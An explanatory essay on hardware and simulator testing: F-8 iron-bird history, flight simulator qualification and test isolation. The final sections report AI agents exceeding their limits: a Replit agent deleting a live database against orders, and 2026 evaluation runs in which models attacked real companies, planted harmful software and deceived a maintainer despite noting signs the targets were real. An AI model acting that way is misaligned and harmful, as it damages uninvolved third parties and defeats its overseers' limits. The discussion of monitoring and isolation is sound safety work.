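To reproduce a twisting moment of 4,000 newton-metres from the air, a load actuator on an 8-centimetre arm has to push with 50 kilonewtons, about the weight of five tonnes. It also has to move with the surface. When the surface turns at 60 degrees per second, the end of the arm moves 8.4 centimetres per second, so a load actuator that lags by 10 milliseconds is 0.84 millimetres out of place. If the actuator and its oil resist with 20 kilonewtons per millimetre, the lag adds about 17 kilonewtons that the air would not apply in flight. An engineer could easily mistake the result for a weak flight actuator. Dell’Amico therefore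 wants the loading system to respond much faster than the actuator under test, and the loading system's control loop sets the rig's basic rate of 10,000 steps a second.

Gulfstream's rig had to load 12 surfaces at once while a pilot flew by hand, so nobody could program the forces in advance. MTS used 11 hydraulic load actuators and one electric one, with a manifold that releases all hydraulic pressure if the error passes a threshold. The Linköping rig has a similar safeguard, a valve that disconnects the load when it exceeds the value expected from the simulation.

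### The F-8, from first switch-on to first flight

Engineers usually start with single systems, partly because the parts arrive at different times. Virgin Galactic, for example, opened an iron bird for its new spaceships with only the first subsystems in place and planned to add components over the year (OCBC, 2024).

NASA's F-8 rig arrived in March 1971, a month before the flying aircraft went in for conversion, and the two stood side by side so that technicians could apply what they learned on one to the other. The early faults were mundane. The computer came from the Apollo moon programme and needed liquid cooling, and the team found that the inlet and outlet pipes of its cooling plates were reversed. A keyboard and display unit burnt out when it was first switched on because of a mistake about its power supply.

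When the computer first drove the rig's actuators, they moved in steps and shook the machine violently because the computer was sending commands too slowly. Its calculation cycle lasted 30 milliseconds. If it had sent one command per cycle, a surface turning at 20 degrees per second would have jumped 0.6 degrees at a time, 33 times a second. A simulated actuator may well move smoothly through such steps, depending on how detailed its model is. The team smoothed the commands in software just in time, because Raytheon was about to weave the program into the computer's permanent memory. This memory consisted of wires threaded through magnetic cores, so nobody could change the program afterwards without remaking the memory.

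On the rig, engineers also discovered that the data channels needed extra logic to handle failures. The project's second phase, which replaced the Apollo computer with three IBM machines, shows why such logic is delicate. With three good sensors the program took the middle reading, with two it took the average, and with one it used that sensor's reading. If the sensors read 5, 5.1 and 20 degrees per second, the program uses 5.1 and the faulty reading does no harm. But if a second sensor fails after the program has discarded the first, the remaining readings might be 5 and 20, which average 12.5. The program then has to identify the faulty sensor before the surface has moved far, and at 60 degrees per second a surface moves 18 degrees in 0.3 seconds. On a rig, engineers can inject the second failure and measure what the real surface does without risking the aircraft.

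Pilots flew these rigs before an aircraft's first flight. Gary Krier, the project pilot, had spent more than 200 hours in the rig before he took off in May 1972. In the second phase, he rehearsed the planned first flight on the rig about two months beforehand and noticed several odd actuator movements. The team fixed these while others worked on the software. Gulfstream's pilots also flew their rig before the G650's first flight in November 2009, which the company had not done with an earlier design. Its laboratory manager told MTS that the year's tests found areas for improvement in the flight controls. MTS, which is advertising its own equipment, gives neither the number of faults nor the hours of testing.

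The F-8 rig stayed in its hangar for more than 15 years. A test pilot used it to try a side-mounted stick before first flying the YF-16 fighter. The team also used the simulator to check new software. In March 1977, days before the F-8 was due to carry test software for the Space Shuttle, a program restarted unexpectedly in the simulator. Ken Szalai, who led the software team, compared the tape with the printed listing and found two mismatches that several layers of checking had missed. Re-verifying a corrected tape would have taken days. Szalai argued that other tests covered the same sensors, so the team skipped the faulty pre-flight test and flew.

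### Thousands of hours on the ground

Ground testing also gives equipment time to wear out. IBM had predicted that its computers would average 5,494 hours between failures, but by mid-1975 the average was 204. The main cause was a coating on the circuit boards, which the manufacturer had thinned to make it easier to spread. The coating seeped between the layers of each board, expanded as the running computer heated it, and pushed the layers apart. A short functional test at room temperature would probably have missed this.

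The computers had run for about 13,500 hours by final installation, although not all of those were on the iron bird. The second phase then included 169 flights over nine years. If each had lasted 45 minutes, like the first, the three computers would have added only about 380 hours between them. At the low point of 375 hours between failures, they would have failed roughly once in that time, so NASA would have learned very little about their reliability from flights alone.

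Even so, two of the first three flights lost a computer. In September 1976, one failed as Krier levelled off near 40,000 feet at 1.2 times the speed of sound. IBM refurbished every computer, and in January the same one failed again under almost the same conditions. At one failure per 375 hours, a 45-minute flight with three computers has a 0.6% chance of losing one. The chance of that happening on two of three flights is about 1 in 9,000.

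Either that computer had a defect that IBM failed to fix, or something about the flight contributed to the failures. Thin air is an obvious possible cause, since it carries away less heat, and NASA had planned the September flight partly to check the cooling at altitude. Tomayko doesn't establish a cause. Thousands of hours on the ground hadn't exposed the problem, but the work on failure handling succeeded. The system identified each failure within 0.3 seconds, and Krier felt no change in the controls.

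### Faults that stay hidden on the ground

The F-8's ground supplies could not reproduce a malfunctioning engine. In June 1977 a low engine pressure warning cut short a flight meant to test new control software. Rigs can imitate some engine effects. At Linköping, a model calculates the engine's shaft speed and available power, and electric motors can drive the hydraulic pumps to match. Such a setup can reproduce the drop in pump speed when the pilot throttles back, but not a faulty fuel pump or hot air leaking onto a cable.

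Iron birds also don't reproduce how an aircraft's structure bends. An actuator bolted to a stiff frame can't bend the tail as it would in flight, where the bending can reach the aircraft's motion sensors and set off new commands. Engineers measure how the structure bends in separate tests. NASA's *Walter C. Williams Research Aircraft Integration Facility* describes vibration tests that establish how a real aircraft flexes, so engineers can compare the results with their design models.

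The rig simulates the air with equations, so it can be no more accurate than they are. One of the F-8's control modes used the flaps to shift lift towards the fuselage in hard turns, which was meant to reduce bending at the wing root. It helped less than the team had hoped because the flaps also pitched the aircraft. The aircraft then needed a steeper angle to the airflow, which restored some of the bending. A rig would show this only if its aerodynamic model included the pitching effect.

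Pilots also behave differently on the ground, where a bad landing does no harm. In October 1977 the Space Shuttle prototype *Enterprise* began to rock and pitch as Fred Haise brought it down to the runway. The control surfaces responded 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after he moved the stick, so he kept overcorrecting. If a pilot's corrections swing back and forth every two seconds, a quarter-second delay adds 45 degrees of phase lag, which equals the whole margin in the earlier drone example. Tomayko adds that this kind of oscillation requires the pilot to be making urgent, precise corrections. Engineers can measure the delay on a rig, but reproducing the urgency is much harder.

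System tests rarely catch a *sneak circuit*, which is an unplanned path or timing that causes trouble even though every part works. Searching the drawings is a better way to find them. Boeing did this for the F-8, found 76 probable cases and recommended 12 design changes.

### Certification, cost and the alternative

Rig results can support the case that an aircraft is safe enough to certify, but only as far as the rig matches the aircraft in its parts, software version and layout. They are most useful for showing how the aircraft copes with failures such as the loss of a hydraulic supply, because the rig uses the real equipment and such failures are risky to test in flight. They are much less useful for questions such as stalling speed, where the answer comes from the aerodynamic model. Gulfstream says it moved some tests from flight to the rig and showed the rig to staff from the US aviation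 regulator, but the demonstration alone doesn't mean the regulator accepted the results in place of flights.

The F-8 was a research aircraft, so NASA had to satisfy only itself. Szalai's team wrote a one-page report on each software test, giving its aim, set-up, result and conclusion. In August 1976, reviewers went through the reports, cleared two control modes for flight, and held back a third mode and the autopilot for more testing.

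A rig needs roughly a second set of the aircraft's systems. NASA planned to buy three computers for the iron bird and three for the aircraft. IBM's prices rose from $87,000 for the first computer to $130,000 for the last, so the rig's share would have been about $300,000 at 1970s prices. The rig also competes with the aircraft for parts. At times in 1975 only one of the delivered computers worked, too few for a rig meant to test a three-computer system. The first flight of the second phase slipped from December 1974 to August 1976, which Tomayko blames on late hardware and software rather than the testing.

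Manufacturers still think the expense is worthwhile. Aerospace Testing International reports that a Turkish joint venture has built rigs for the Hürjet training jet and the Kaan fighter. The rigs have equipment for injecting faults and are meant to produce evidence for certification. Wisk, which is developing a self-flying air taxi, runs an iron bird in Fremont, California, to test and debug each component before it reaches the aircraft. Because there will be no pilot on board to notice a strange response and take over, it would make sense for such a company to spend even more of its rig time on failures.

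A separate rig may not be worth building for a single aircraft. NASA decided that it was better and cheaper to test the systems of its experimental X-59 on the aircraft itself, and engineers called this "aluminum bird" testing after the metal that makes up most of the airframe. This approach removes any doubt about whether the rig matches the aircraft. But the tests have to wait until the aircraft is built, and an injected fault that goes wrong can damage the only one there is.

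## How much a simulator may count for: flight simulator qualification levels

Regulators accept simulation most readily in pilot training. A regulator examines an airline's simulator and, if it matches the aircraft closely enough, lets it replace specified parts of pilots' in-flight training and checking. This permission is called *qualification credit*. Here the pilot is the controller and the aircraft is the plant, although training is meant to improve the controller as well as test it.

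The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) long treated simulator sessions as a supplement to training in the aircraft, never a full replacement. According to FAA (2006), a new appendix to the airline rules in 1980 let simulators count for up to 100% of training and checking, depending on their qualification level.

### Four levels

The FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016) sets the technical standards for *full flight simulators*, which combine a replica cockpit with a moving platform and a simulated outside view. The table gives the main requirements and, in simplified form, the credit allowed under the airline rules as of 2014.

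| Level | Motion | View outside | How far its response may lag the aircraft's | Training and checking it may replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 directions: pitch, roll, up and down | 45° wide, 30° high for each pilot | 300 ms | Instrument approaches and many emergencies, but not taxiing, normal take-offs or landings |
| B | As Level A | As Level A | 300 ms | Also the landings in periodic checks and the take-offs and landings that keep a pilot current |
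| C | All 6 directions | 176° wide, 36° high | 100 ms for motion and instruments, 120 ms for the view | All flight training on a new type, for pilots with enough experience |
| D | As Level C, plus vibrations that match the aircraft's | As Level C | As Level C | Nearly all flight training and checking, for any pilot |

The credit depends on what the simulator can reproduce. A Level A simulator doesn't have to model *ground effect*, the change in lift and drag close to the runway, so it would be poorly suited to learning to land. Delay also matters near the runway, because it can lead a pilot to overcorrect, as Haise did in the *Enterprise*.

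At Level C the credit also depends on the pilot's experience. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), first officers could do their initial training in a Level C simulator if they already had the flying experience required for an airline transport licence. An FAA interpretation of the rules gives the example of a commercial pilot without that experience, who still has to fly certain manoeuvres in an aircraft. The difference between Levels C and D may since have narrowed, because the version of the rules that CustomsMobile checked in July 2026 lists their credits together.

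Even with a Level D simulator, some training and checking still takes place in the aircraft. RisingUp, which hosts a copy of the older text, lists a check on an ordinary route, some training on a stationary aircraft, and a period of operating experience. Pilots gain that experience on airline flights under the supervision of a check pilot, so a pilot's first flight in the real type can have passengers on board.

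European airlines call the same arrangement *zero flight time training*. BAA Training's *Zero Flight Time Training (ZFTT)* offers it only to pilots who already work for an airline. On other courses, trainees usually fly a few circuits in an empty aircraft. CAA Oman's *Foreign ATO Approval Assessment Checklist* calls for at least four landings if the trainee has more than 500 hours on similar aircraft, and six otherwise.

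### One take-off, compared with the real one

The *sponsor* of a simulator, usually an airline or training company, must compile a *qualification test guide*, a set of tests that compare the simulator with the aircraft. The evidence must include the manufacturer's flight-test data.

One of these tests is a normal take-off. The manufacturer records a real take-off from brake release until the aircraft is at least 61 metres up. The FAA requires one recording near the maximum weight and another at a light weight with the centre of gravity towards the tail. The simulator then takes off under the same conditions, typically with a program replaying the test pilot's control movements, and engineers plot its results over the recorded ones.

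Suppose the two compare as follows shortly after lift-off. The tolerances are real and the other figures are invented.

| Quantity | Aircraft | Simulator | Difference | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 165 knots | 163.5 knots | −1.5 | ±3 | Pass |
| Nose-up pitch | 15.0° | 14.2° | −0.8° | ±1.5° | Pass |
| Angle of attack (between wing and oncoming air) | 7.0° | 6.6° | −0.4° | ±1.5° | Pass |
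| Height | 50 m | 42 m | −8 m | ±6 m | Fail |

The simulator fails because one quantity is out of tolerance. The aircraft is climbing at about 12 metres per second, so a simulated takeoff two-thirds of a second late would produce the error. An engineer might trace this to a simulated tail that raises the nose too slowly. Increasing the simulated tail's effect would also change how the simulator handles in cruise and on landing, so the engineer would have to repeat those tests too.

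Adding a correction that works only during this take-off would be quicker. The FAA forbids models that are correct only at the test points, but no finite set of tests can fully enforce this rule. Pilots qualified on the aircraft provide some further protection, as they must fly all the tasks relevant to the simulator's level and confirm that it handles like the aircraft.

The FAA explains the tolerances by saying that modelling and reference data are often inexact. They don't come from studies of how pilots learn. Where the rules give two tolerances, the sponsor may normally use the looser one. For the tightest turn on the ground, the choice is between 0.9 metres and 20% of the turn radius, so the simulator of an aircraft with a 25-metre turn radius can be 5 metres out and still pass.

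Once the simulator qualifies, its test results go into a master guide, and the sponsor repeats the tests every year. If the simulated take-off was 4 metres low in the first year and is 7 metres low in the second, something in the software or machinery has changed and the sponsor has to correct it. Staff must also check the simulator within the 24 hours before use and log every fault. If a part breaks, the sponsor can't use the simulator for manoeuvres that need that part, but can still use it for others.

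Events that automatically end a simulator's qualification include missing an inspection, losing the master guide for more than 30 days, and moving the simulator to a new location, however close. Before using a simulator with modified handling, the sponsor has to notify the regulator and wait up to 21 days for an objection.

### The validated envelope

A simulator can produce an answer for any flight condition, including those nobody has measured. The *validated envelope* is the range of conditions for which data supports its answers.

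Suppose flight tests cover angles of attack up to 12 degrees. Over that range, the wing's lift coefficient (a measure of its lift at a given speed) rises by 0.1 per degree, reaching 1.4. If the programmer extends the line, the coefficient reaches 2.2 at 20 degrees. A real wing might stall at 16 degrees, when the air stops flowing smoothly over it, and have a coefficient of only 1.2 at 20. The simulated wing would then have nearly twice the lift of the real one. A pilot who pulled the nose up further to stop losing height would find that it worked, and would learn the wrong response to a stall.

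The envelope has to cover combinations of conditions. An aircraft may have flown at a high angle of attack while pointing straight ahead, and with a large *sideslip* (air arriving from one side) at a low angle of attack, but never with both at once. For exercises in recovering from *upsets*, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees, the FAA requires a live display that shows the instructor when the simulated aircraft leaves the envelope and how much confidence the model deserves in each region, depending on whether the data came from flight tests or predictions.

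An instructor should not normally start the exercise by weakening the simulated controls to force the aircraft into an upset, since the pilot might learn that the controls work badly. In fly-by-wire aircraft, starting with the simulator already in an unusual attitude can put the flight-control software in the wrong state. Starliner's piecemeal tests had a similar weakness.

### Losing credit for one task

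In November 2013 the FAA added stall and upset training to its requirements for airlines. A second rule, which followed in March 2016, defined how faithful a simulator must be for the new exercises, according to the FAA's *Air Carrier Training*. That rule, *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), set new standards for simulating full stalls.

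The model now has to extend at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack at which the pilot can clearly identify the stall. If the pilot can identify it at 16 degrees, the model must reach 26 degrees. The model also has to reproduce weakened controls, sudden rolls that the pilot didn't command, and some apparent randomness, where these occur in the real aircraft. A pilot whom the FAA accepts as an expert must evaluate the result, and the sponsor has to declare any known limitations.

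Sponsors may decline to do this, but in stall training their simulators then count only for *approach-to-stall* exercises, which end when the stall warning activates. A Level D simulator without a validated stall model can still replace the aircraft for landings and engine failures, so the sponsor loses credit only for exercises that lack evidence.

The stall rule relies partly on judgement because collecting thorough flight data would mean repeatedly putting a real airliner into a full stall, at some risk to the crew. An expert's approval is weaker evidence than a match with recorded flight data, particularly if the expert has rarely stalled that type of aircraft. But without a simulator, most airline pilots would probably never practise a full stall in anything like the aircraft they fly.

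### Fourteen features instead of one letter

Europe has begun to replace the single letter with separate ratings for 14 features of each training device, including flight-control forces, handling on the ground, sound, motion and weather. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), each feature is rated "none", "generic", "representative" or "specific", and the list of ratings is the device's *capability signature*. Most of the regulation will apply from 30 April 2028. The existing standards remain in force until then, according to AFM.aero's *EASA introduces capability based FSTD qualification framework in 2026*.

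The regulation includes a table that converts the old aeroplane levels into ratings for 14 features. Level D becomes "specific" for all 14. Level C is the same, except that sound, vibration and the view outside need only be "representative". A device must match or exceed the required rating for every feature to count as equivalent to an old level, so excellent motion can't make up for a poor model of the aircraft's handling.

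For training on a particular aircraft type, an airline will instead be able to match the device to the task. Practising a hydraulic failure requires accurate aircraft systems and controls, but perhaps not a detailed runway. *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), presents this approach as more flexible and a better reflection of what each device can do.

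The drawback is that somebody has to decide which features each task needs, and a mistake could give credit to an unsuitable device. Owners of many existing simulators can also have a signature assigned from the conversion table without a new evaluation, so some signatures will reflect the old level and others a new evaluation.

The European Commission bars airlines from using a real aeroplane to practise recovery from upsets, wind shear near the ground, or landing with the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail, which tilts to keep the aircraft in balance) jammed in the wrong position, so pilots have to practise these in a simulator. Nobody can check this training against the same lesson in the air. The evidence has to come from how well the simulator matches whatever data exists, and occasionally from a pilot who meets the emergency in service.

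### Does physical motion earn its place?

Motion is a useful test of whether greater fidelity improves training, because a simulator's motion platform can imitate only part of what a pilot feels. An airliner that accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared for 30 seconds travels more than a kilometre. A simulator with a metre of travel can reproduce that acceleration for only about 0.9 seconds. It therefore gives the pilot a short push and then slowly tilts back by about 15 degrees, so that gravity presses the pilot into the seat. This method works less well in upset recoveries, where the forces can be larger and change quickly.

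Research has found little training benefit from simulator motion. AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes a 1985 study at Ohio State University in which pressure cues in the seat produced the same performance as moving the whole body. A 1990 Navy study of five experiments found no significant difference in how well training with and without motion carried over to later flying. A 2005 meta-analysis found a slight but not statistically significant advantage for motion.

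The pooled estimate of motion's benefit was 0.16 standard deviations, which would raise an average pilot to about the 56th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. An experiment would need roughly 600 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Most simulator experiments are far smaller, so they would usually find "no significant difference" whether or not the effect existed. Such null results are better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

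Many studies also test the trainees in a simulator with motion rather than in an aircraft. This is cheaper and safer, but it relies on the simulator's motion being realistic enough to stand in for flight.

The best argument for keeping motion concerns sudden events. When an engine fails during take-off, the pilot may feel the aircraft swing before noticing it on the instruments, and a late response could be disastrous. Averaging results from that exercise with results from gentle turns and routine approaches could hide a benefit of motion. Wrongly removing motion would also be a worse mistake than keeping it unnecessarily, because a pilot trained in a Level D simulator may go straight to carrying passengers. Pilots consistently prefer motion (O'Malley et al., 2016), but their preference is weak evidence of what they learn.

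On this evidence, regulators have reason to keep requiring motion for training on sudden disturbances and to relax that requirement for practising checklists and aircraft systems. Money spent on moving platforms might do more good if spent on extra hours in fixed simulators. The European signature makes such a division possible, although experiments so far haven't established exactly which tasks need motion.

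### Virtual patients and virtual roads

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave similar credit in 2008, when it accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal trials for certain insulin treatments. The simulator contains 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children who respond differently to meals and insulin. One use is to test programs that read a patient's blood sugar and adjust an insulin pump. This is software-in-the-loop testing, because the program is the controller and the simulated patient is the plant.

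The credit lets a developer skip animal trials, but the developer still has to test the system on people before selling it. That limit makes the decision easier to defend, because an animal is also only a model of a patient, and a few dogs can't represent the differences between a small child and a large adult. Replacing the first human trial would require much stronger evidence. The FDA's 2023 guidance on modelling for medical devices applies the same reasoning more widely, so the evidence a model needs depends on how heavily the decision relies on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

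Simulators for automated vehicles are harder to validate than flight simulators. EU rules from 2022 require manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible, including by comparing simulated results with physical tests, and the new UN rules mentioned earlier include a similar requirement. Track and road tests remain part of the approval. Makers of flight simulators can measure how one aircraft type behaves and compare the model with it, but a driving simulator also has to reproduce other drivers and pedestrians, whose behaviour varies between towns and changes in response to the car. A manufacturer can validate its model of the brakes with a few dozen stops, but no comparable test would establish how a cyclist will react to a hesitant automated car.

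### A credit scheme for the altitude-hold drone

Suppose a delivery company has to fly 200 outdoor tests after every change to its drone's altitude-hold program, and asks its regulator to accept simulated flights in place of some of them. The regulator could start by listing the tasks the tests cover. It might accept simulated flights for holding 40 metres in a steady wind, but not for the last two metres of a descent unless the simulator included prop wash.

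The company would then need recordings from the real drone, preferably made by people who didn't build the simulator. The regulator could hold some of them back until the simulator was finished, which would make it harder to tune the model to the tests. Tolerances should depend on the decision the simulator is used to make. If a program fails when it strays more than 50 centimetres from its target, a simulator that can be 40 centimetres out is of little use, but one accurate to 5 centimetres will settle all but the closest cases.

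If the recordings only cover winds of up to 8 metres per second, a simulated flight in a wind of 12 metres per second can still help engineers find faults, but it shouldn't count towards the 200. The company would have to repeat the comparison after fitting new propellers or a heavier battery, or after updating the simulator. It would still need some outdoor flights, just as airline pilots still need some real ones, and how many depends partly on how far it can combine simulated and real results statistically.

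The company could also use the simulator to fly old versions of the program with known faults and see whether each fault appears as it did outdoors, a check that is difficult with pilots.

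## Keeping tests from acting on live systems

An engineer who replays old faults on a test bench has to keep them from affecting live systems. Suppose the delivery company's HIL bench shares a radio network with its working drones. When the bench runs the program with the misplaced decimal point, the motor commands could reach a drone above somebody's garden. Staff can also mistake a real fault for a test. If a working drone reports a failed barometer, a technician who has watched the bench simulate that failure all morning might ignore the message.

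*Isolation* covers measures that stop a test from acting on the live system and measures that stop people or machines from mistaking a live event for a test. It matters more as fidelity improves, because a more realistic test is harder to tell apart from real operation.

### Separate networks and credentials

The most reliable measure is to have no connection between the test and the live system. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, lacked that separation on 9 November 1979, when data from a test scenario got into its live warning computers. Screens at several command posts showed a large Soviet attack, and the United States launched fighters. Officers identified the false alarm within minutes by checking the satellites and radars directly, which the test data hadn't reached and which showed no attack. NORAD later built a separate facility for testing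 its software.

A *credential*, such as a password or digital key, proves to a system that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. The company's drones might accept only commands signed with the fleet's key, while the bench signs with a different one. If somebody plugs the bench into the wrong network, the drones receive its commands but reject them. If the separate network and the separate key each fail once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million runs. But if an engineer builds the bench by copying a live ground station, the copy includes both the network settings and the key, so both safeguards fail together.

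In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a project that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had ordered the agent to change nothing, but it still had credentials that allowed changes. Replit's chief executive promised to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. With that separation, the same mistake would have deleted only test records. An agent that only needs to read live data can have read-only access.

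### Labelled data and different screens

Some test data has to pass through live equipment to test that equipment. Each message should then carry a label marking it as a test, and every recipient has to act on the label. The Nasdaq stock exchange sends out test prices as part of its evening routine. On 3 July 2017 several financial websites displayed them as real, showing many companies at $123.47 a share. Amazon, which had closed at about $954, appeared to have lost 87% of its value. Nasdaq blamed outside firms for passing on the test data. The false prices did little harm because the market had already closed.

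Engineers also have to decide how a live system handles a message that has lost its label. If the system treats the message as real, stray test data can set off a false alarm, but if it assumes a test, it may ignore a genuine one. For share prices it is safer to discard the message, since a missing price does little damage for a few seconds. For a missile warning or a report of a failed barometer, it is safer to assume the message is real and have a person check it against another source.

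Labels have to be just as obvious on the screens where people give commands. On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an officer at Hawaii's emergency agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The software listed test and live alerts in the same menu and showed the same confirmation prompt for both. Giving the live screen a different colour and requiring the operator to type "live" would make it harder to choose the wrong one by accident.

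But the officer later said he had believed the attack was real. The recording that started the drill included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". A better screen wouldn't have stopped him, because he meant to send a live alert. The agency then required two people to approve each alert. This guards against both slips and misunderstandings, as long as the same recording hasn't misled the second person. The agency also took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because nobody had prepared one, so it helps to write the correction before the drill.

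### Checks, logs and a stop rule

Isolation can fail after it is set up, for example when someone adds a machine or forgets to close a connection opened to download an update. The team should check isolation before every run by trying to connect to the outside rather than by reading the settings. A short script inside the test environment tries every available route to an outside machine that the team owns, and the run starts only if every attempt fails. The script should also contact something inside the environment that it ought to reach, because a broken script that can't reach anything would otherwise make the environment look isolated.

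A simulated message to an invented company may reach a real company with the same name. Internet standards reserve certain address endings for tests, including ".test" and ".example", so no real website can use them. However, any system that recognises these endings can detect the test.

Logs let a team that discovers a fault months later search for every run that used the faulty set-up. A commentary in SC Media says the record of each run should include the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the list of permitted targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. It also suggests that customers of an outside tester should have a contractual right to such a search, even if the tester found the fault during someone else's test.

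A *stop rule* states in advance which signs of contact with a live system will end the test, and who or what will end it. On the drone bench, one such sign would be a message with the serial number of a drone in service. The rule works best if the bench halts automatically, because an engineer with a deadline may be tempted to dismiss the message. The rule should also call for stopping when the signs are unclear. If a false stop wastes 20 minutes and a stray command could bring down a drone, many false stops are worth accepting to prevent one crash.

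### A test environment left open to the internet

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers before releasing them. They often use a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model must find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. To measure the model's full ability, they usually switch off the filters that block such behaviour in public versions and rely on isolation to prevent harm instead. In July 2026 some OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and reached live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the cases that follow, testers had left the connection to live systems open, by mistake or, in one case, on purpose, so the models did not have to break out.

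In response to the OpenAI disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment.

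In four of the runs, the model Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real computers ran it. An unreleased research model got into a third organisation's application. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

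Other companies then reported cases from Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) said that one of its models had broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta's case is less well documented. In a letter to the company, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and dated Meta's disclosure to 5 August. The News reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed that company's internal systems, which would be more serious than reading data.

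Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on the name clash. The firm normally checks that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but this time it missed a little-known website. It had also given the models the intended target's internal addresses, and the vast majority of runs stayed inside the practice network. Irregular now plans to recheck the names and set-up before each run, document the set-up more clearly with its customers and review more of the models' actions by hand.

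The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who points out that rechecking names before each run directly helps only if the real website appeared after Irregular had designed the exercise. Irregular also traces the customers' disclosures to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The open connection can explain all three incidents, which a clash of names can't, and the clash would have done no harm without it.

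Carefully reading a sample of logs would probably not have exposed the problem. If Anthropic had read the logs of 1,000 randomly chosen runs out of its 141,006, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. It would have needed to read about 15,000 for an even chance.

Automatic monitoring is difficult because the models are supposed to attack things. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs, 10 of which strayed outside the test environment, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even if it catches every real incident, it raises about 100 false alarms for each one.

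Checking where a model connects is easier than judging what it does. An attack on the practice network and an attack on a real company may look much the same, but only the second involves an outside address. The test environment can therefore block every address that isn't on an approved list. Some exercises need internet access to be realistic, though, because real attackers use it. Testers could meet part of that need by adding particular sites to the list or by copying the necessary tools into the practice network beforehand.

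Even a large review can miss cases if nobody recorded which environments were open. In September Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, which its July search had missed because the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Using Claude to check records of Claude is a weakness, since the reviewer might make the same mistakes as the model it is checking, but it did find all four known incidents, and it found no others as serious. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate. METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own tests.

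### Internet access given on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) left internet access on so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

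OpenAI says that AISI's instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and put several other systems out of bounds, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed. Isolating a test therefore includes checking that it has a permitted solution.

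AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the runs began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. It has since said it will add some, control network access more finely, and require testers to justify internet access each time. It admits it accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

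These problems extend beyond AISI and Irregular. ComplexDiscovery cites an incident involving the Chinese model Kimi in a test run by another firm, Frontier Security.

### Models that saw signs of a real target

In July Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as failures of the test environment, arguing that the models believed they were in a simulation because it had told them so. But in all four runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real. It assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the correct year, 2026.

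In September Anthropic withdrew much of its explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run piece by piece, without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, so the task itself seems to have biased its interpretation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

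During the incident, the research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. In July, Anthropic described this as a reason for cautious optimism. But in later replays the same model usually continued, so the original stop may have been luck.

In October, Anthropic published further replays of the AISI incident. They suggest that the timing of a warning matters a great deal. The table uses the figures in Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

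| Point in the run | What Anthropic added | Share of replays in which Mythos 5 attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing | 83% |
| Before the attack | A warning that its actions could harm real people | 13% |
| During the attack | Nothing | 98% |
| During the attack | Evidence that the people were real | 95% |

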